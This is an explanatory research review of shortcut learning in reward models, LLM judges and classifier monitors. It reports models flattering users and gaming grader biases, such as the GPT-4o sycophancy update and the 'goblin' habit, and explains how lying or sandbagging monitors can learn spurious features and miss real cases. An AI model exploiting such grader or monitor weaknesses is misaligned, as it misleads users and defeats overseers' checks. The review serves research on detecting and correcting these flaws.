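Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, tried to make a reward model ignore several cues. Their method, PRISM, works like this:

1. Software measures each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary. GPT-4o rates other attributes from 0 to 10, including creativity, helpfulness and sycophancy, which means excessive agreement or flattery.
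2. For each pair, the method calculates how similar the two answers are on these measures. Training demands a slightly larger score gap when they are similar, because the cues can't explain people's choice in those pairs.
3. A second penalty grows with the correlation between the scores and each cue.

For one pair, the loss is roughly

−log σ(gap − λ₁ · similarity) + λ₂ · (sum of squared correlations)

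where σ is the function in the first formula and the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The similarity adjustment is gentle. The researchers raised λ₁ from 0.01 to at most 0.1 during training. Even at 0.1, if the gap is zero, a pair with identical cues gets a correction only about 5% larger than a pair with very different ones.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, PRISM chose the better answer 87.8% of the time. A conventionally trained reward model built on a base model of the same size scored 83.6%, and the best earlier method scored 87.0%. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and more weakly with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero.

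PRISM's training directly penalises such correlations, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the style favours the wrong answer, PRISM got 46.9% right, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 90.6% on the easy pairs. It was apparently still using style, perhaps through formatting, which was not one of the measured cues. Helpfulness is also an odd cue to include, since it is much of what people want a reward model to detect.

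### Biases in newer reward models and judges

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including some of the best public ones. On maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one, and then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model, DeBERTa, favoured padding, but several newer ones were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

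The reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began by saying that the writer wasn't entirely sure, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without help and added a suggested answer from the user.

| Reward model | Preferred the user's answer when it was wrong | Preferred the user's answer when it was right |
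| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

If every user in the test had been right, the AllenAI model would have looked almost perfect.

The researchers then tried a simple correction. For length, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, over padded answers and over unpadded ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction p, and they removed the part of each activation h that lies along it:

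h_new = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases toward length and hedging, and lowered average accuracy on a general test by less than one point. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with those who were right or had other drawbacks. Users are often right, so agreement with them is partly a legitimate signal.

#### Language models as judges

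Developers also ask ordinary language models to compare answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 such judges and seven reward models for 12 biases. They started with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. For most of the biases, a language model removed a cue, such as a confident tone, from the better answer and added it to the worse one. A stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. The researchers then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

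| Judge | Accuracy before the changes | Correct verdicts that became wrong, all biases | Length only | Attractive formatting only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained as a judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B, a reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% |
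| AllenAI Llama 8B, a reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but one was twice as easy to mislead. Likewise, the copies of BERT had similar accuracy but relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

Some of these reversals are probably unrelated to the cues. For the Skywork model, 288 correct verdicts became wrong, but 243 wrong ones became right, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. Many of its verdicts may have been so close that any rewriting could reverse them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 1,087 and 118, which is strong evidence that the cues misled it. All the judges in the table are now old models.

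Judges can also have opposite biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A standard length penalty would therefore help with some judges and make others worse. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found similar faults in judges that grade answers about pictures. They were even more vulnerable to padding than to the order of the answers, and they tended to favour their own answers. Other cues are harder to guess in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which automatically searches for a reward model's preferences, found that one model apparently rewarded prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

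Benchmarks for reward models also contain cues. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's search on RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench. Among its safety questions, the odds of being the preferred answer were 161 times higher for apologetic refusals. Among its maths questions, a teacher-like opening predicted the preferred answer. They did not test any reward models on these cues, so the result shows only that a reward model could score higher by using them.

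Giving the judge written principles may not stop it from favouring features those principles discourage. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model chose between answers with guidance from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to those choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model scores answers on named criteria, so the researchers could at least see that weight and penalise it.

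### When a model learns to please its grader

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

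OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage this personality. When staff compared answers to the same problem, the signal tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The language model learned to use these words, but the grader may not have been responding to the words themselves, since answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and rescoring the answers would have tested this.

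The habit also spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says this happened because developers reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which reinforced the habit. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the same habit of mentioning goblins.

An earlier case was more serious. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI explained, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal.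 These ratings record whether users liked an answer, which is only a proxy for whether it was good for them.

#### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Correcting one bias may make another worse, as with the celebrity photographs, where removing hair colour increased a model's reliance on earrings. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by training a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a reward model while subtracting points for length. They trained it four times at each penalty strength.

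| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen only shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues think the model started using confidence instead of length to earn points. The length penalty caused confidence to rise and trivia accuracy to fall, since neither changed in training without it. But confidence rose only slightly, and trivia accuracy may have fallen partly because shorter answers left less room to work out a fact.

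They also re-examined a published correction for length bias. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models gave shorter answers higher scores after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. The near-zero correlations reported for PRISM could hide a similar problem if they were also calculated across different prompts.

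Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature, or gone too far and made the answers worse. In the proof, only the language model that training starts from varies. The reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, so the test scores are identical, but the trained models differ. Developers therefore need to examine what the trained model writes and measure several features, including ones they didn't try to correct. Of 30 published corrections in the paper's survey, none came with all of this evidence.

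### Which feature does a monitor learn?

Developers also train classifiers to detect behaviour such as lying. They often lack natural examples and have to create artificial ones, which may all share a feature unrelated to the behaviour. For instance, if every example of a model deliberately underperforming came from one artificial procedure, the classifier might learn to recognise the procedure and miss real cases.

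A 2026 experiment tested which of two features a classifier learns when both predict the label perfectly. In one case, the training passages were Spanish texts containing code and English texts in prose. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English texts containing code, and it sorted them by language.

They repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, medical subjects and false claims. These gave 663 usable pairs, and the features in each pair could be combined in two ways (Spanish with code, or Spanish with prose), making 1,326 contests. A language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and another model checked that each passage had the intended features.

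The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two main ways. They either fine-tuned the whole model to answer with the right category, or left it unchanged and trained a *probe*, a small classifier, on its internal activations. Probes need little compute, which makes them attractive as monitors.

#### One number for each feature

For each contest between features A and B, the researchers measured how strongly the classifier followed A instead of B on the new passages, as an average of the log-odds. They found that they could give each feature a single strength s such that

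preference for A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts the result. A preference of 5 corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from all the others and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Each feature also appeared in many other pairs, so this doesn't show that anyone could predict the strength of a new feature.

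Language was among the strongest features, along with leetspeak, which replaces letters with numbers. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a model's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. A monitor for lying could therefore easily learn to detect tone or format instead if the lies in its training data also differed from the true statements in those ways.

There is a simple explanation for the probes. Suppose Spanish shifts a passage's average activations by a and English shifts them by −a, while code shifts them by b and prose by −b. The two training classes are then centred at a + b and −a − b, and a simple probe scores each passage by how far it lies in the direction a + b. Spanish prose is at a − b, so its score is

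(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

If language shifts the activations more than code does, the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. The measured strengths of the probes fitted this account well. Fine-tuned models followed it less closely, and the researchers couldn't identify the reason. The relative size of these shifts may have the same kind of effect as the availability of a feature in the earlier experiments on shortcut learning.

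#### Trying to help the weaker feature

The researchers tried several ways to make a classifier learn the weaker feature:

- **Naming it.** An instruction to classify the passages by the intended feature usually helped fine-tuned models but hardly affected probes.
- **Making it more obvious.** For lying, every sentence became an outrageous falsehood. More intense versions of the losing feature shifted fine-tuned models by 3.7 on the log-odds scale, but probes by only 0.22. Only one of 663 probe contests changed its winner.
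- **Adding a third combination.** When training also included, say, English code with the intended label, classifiers handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. The failures were mostly with behaviours such as lying.

The lying result may partly reflect the small model's limited knowledge, since a model can't sort passages by truth without knowing the facts. When the researchers fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features became stronger, harmful advice most of all, and naming the intended feature worked even for lying. Probes on the larger model were still harder to redirect.

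A single strength score also can't explain some results. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. If only strength mattered, the model would have learned the same feature both times.

A smaller version of the experiment, with 21 features, included reward models. When better answers also had a particular style, the reward models tended to give priority to the same features as the classifiers had.

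The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. A person designed the experiments, but AI systems did most of the work and sometimes misinterpreted instructions, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The biggest worry was the artificial passages, which the researcher had only spot-checked. Real training data will also rarely link two features perfectly, so a monitor in practice may have some counterexamples to learn from.

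### Removing features from inside a classifier

Adding counterexamples requires data in which the cue and the label disagree. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) proposes SHIFT, a method that doesn't need such data. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's activations into a long list of features. Only a few features are active for any given text, and people can often work out what each one represents.

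The researchers tested SHIFT on a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then did the following:

1. They found the 67 internal features that contributed most to the classifier's answers.
2. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged that 55 had nothing to do with the task. Some, for instance, promoted words associated with women.
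3. They switched those 55 off.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the original data.

The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
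| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, though the researchers corrected the classifier without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

Critics who repeated the experiment objected that the test was too easy because individual words reveal a person's gender. Ten of the 55 features came from the model's first layer, which looks up each word separately, and switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy. The critics then deleted words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" from the training biographies instead of using SHIFT. A simple classifier trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy, with a worst-group accuracy of 89.2%.

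The critics objected to the test and did not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. SHIFT also has an advantage over deleting words. Someone has to know that gender is the problem before deleting "she", whereas a person using SHIFT might discover this by looking through the features. But the biographies can't show whether SHIFT would work on a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

The critics suggested separating sycophancy from correctness in a reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) has since used sparse autoencoders to reduce biases in reward models. Sycophancy will probably be harder to remove than gender was, because no list of words identifies it and because the simpler correction that Fein and colleagues tried could not separate harmful agreement from useful agreement.
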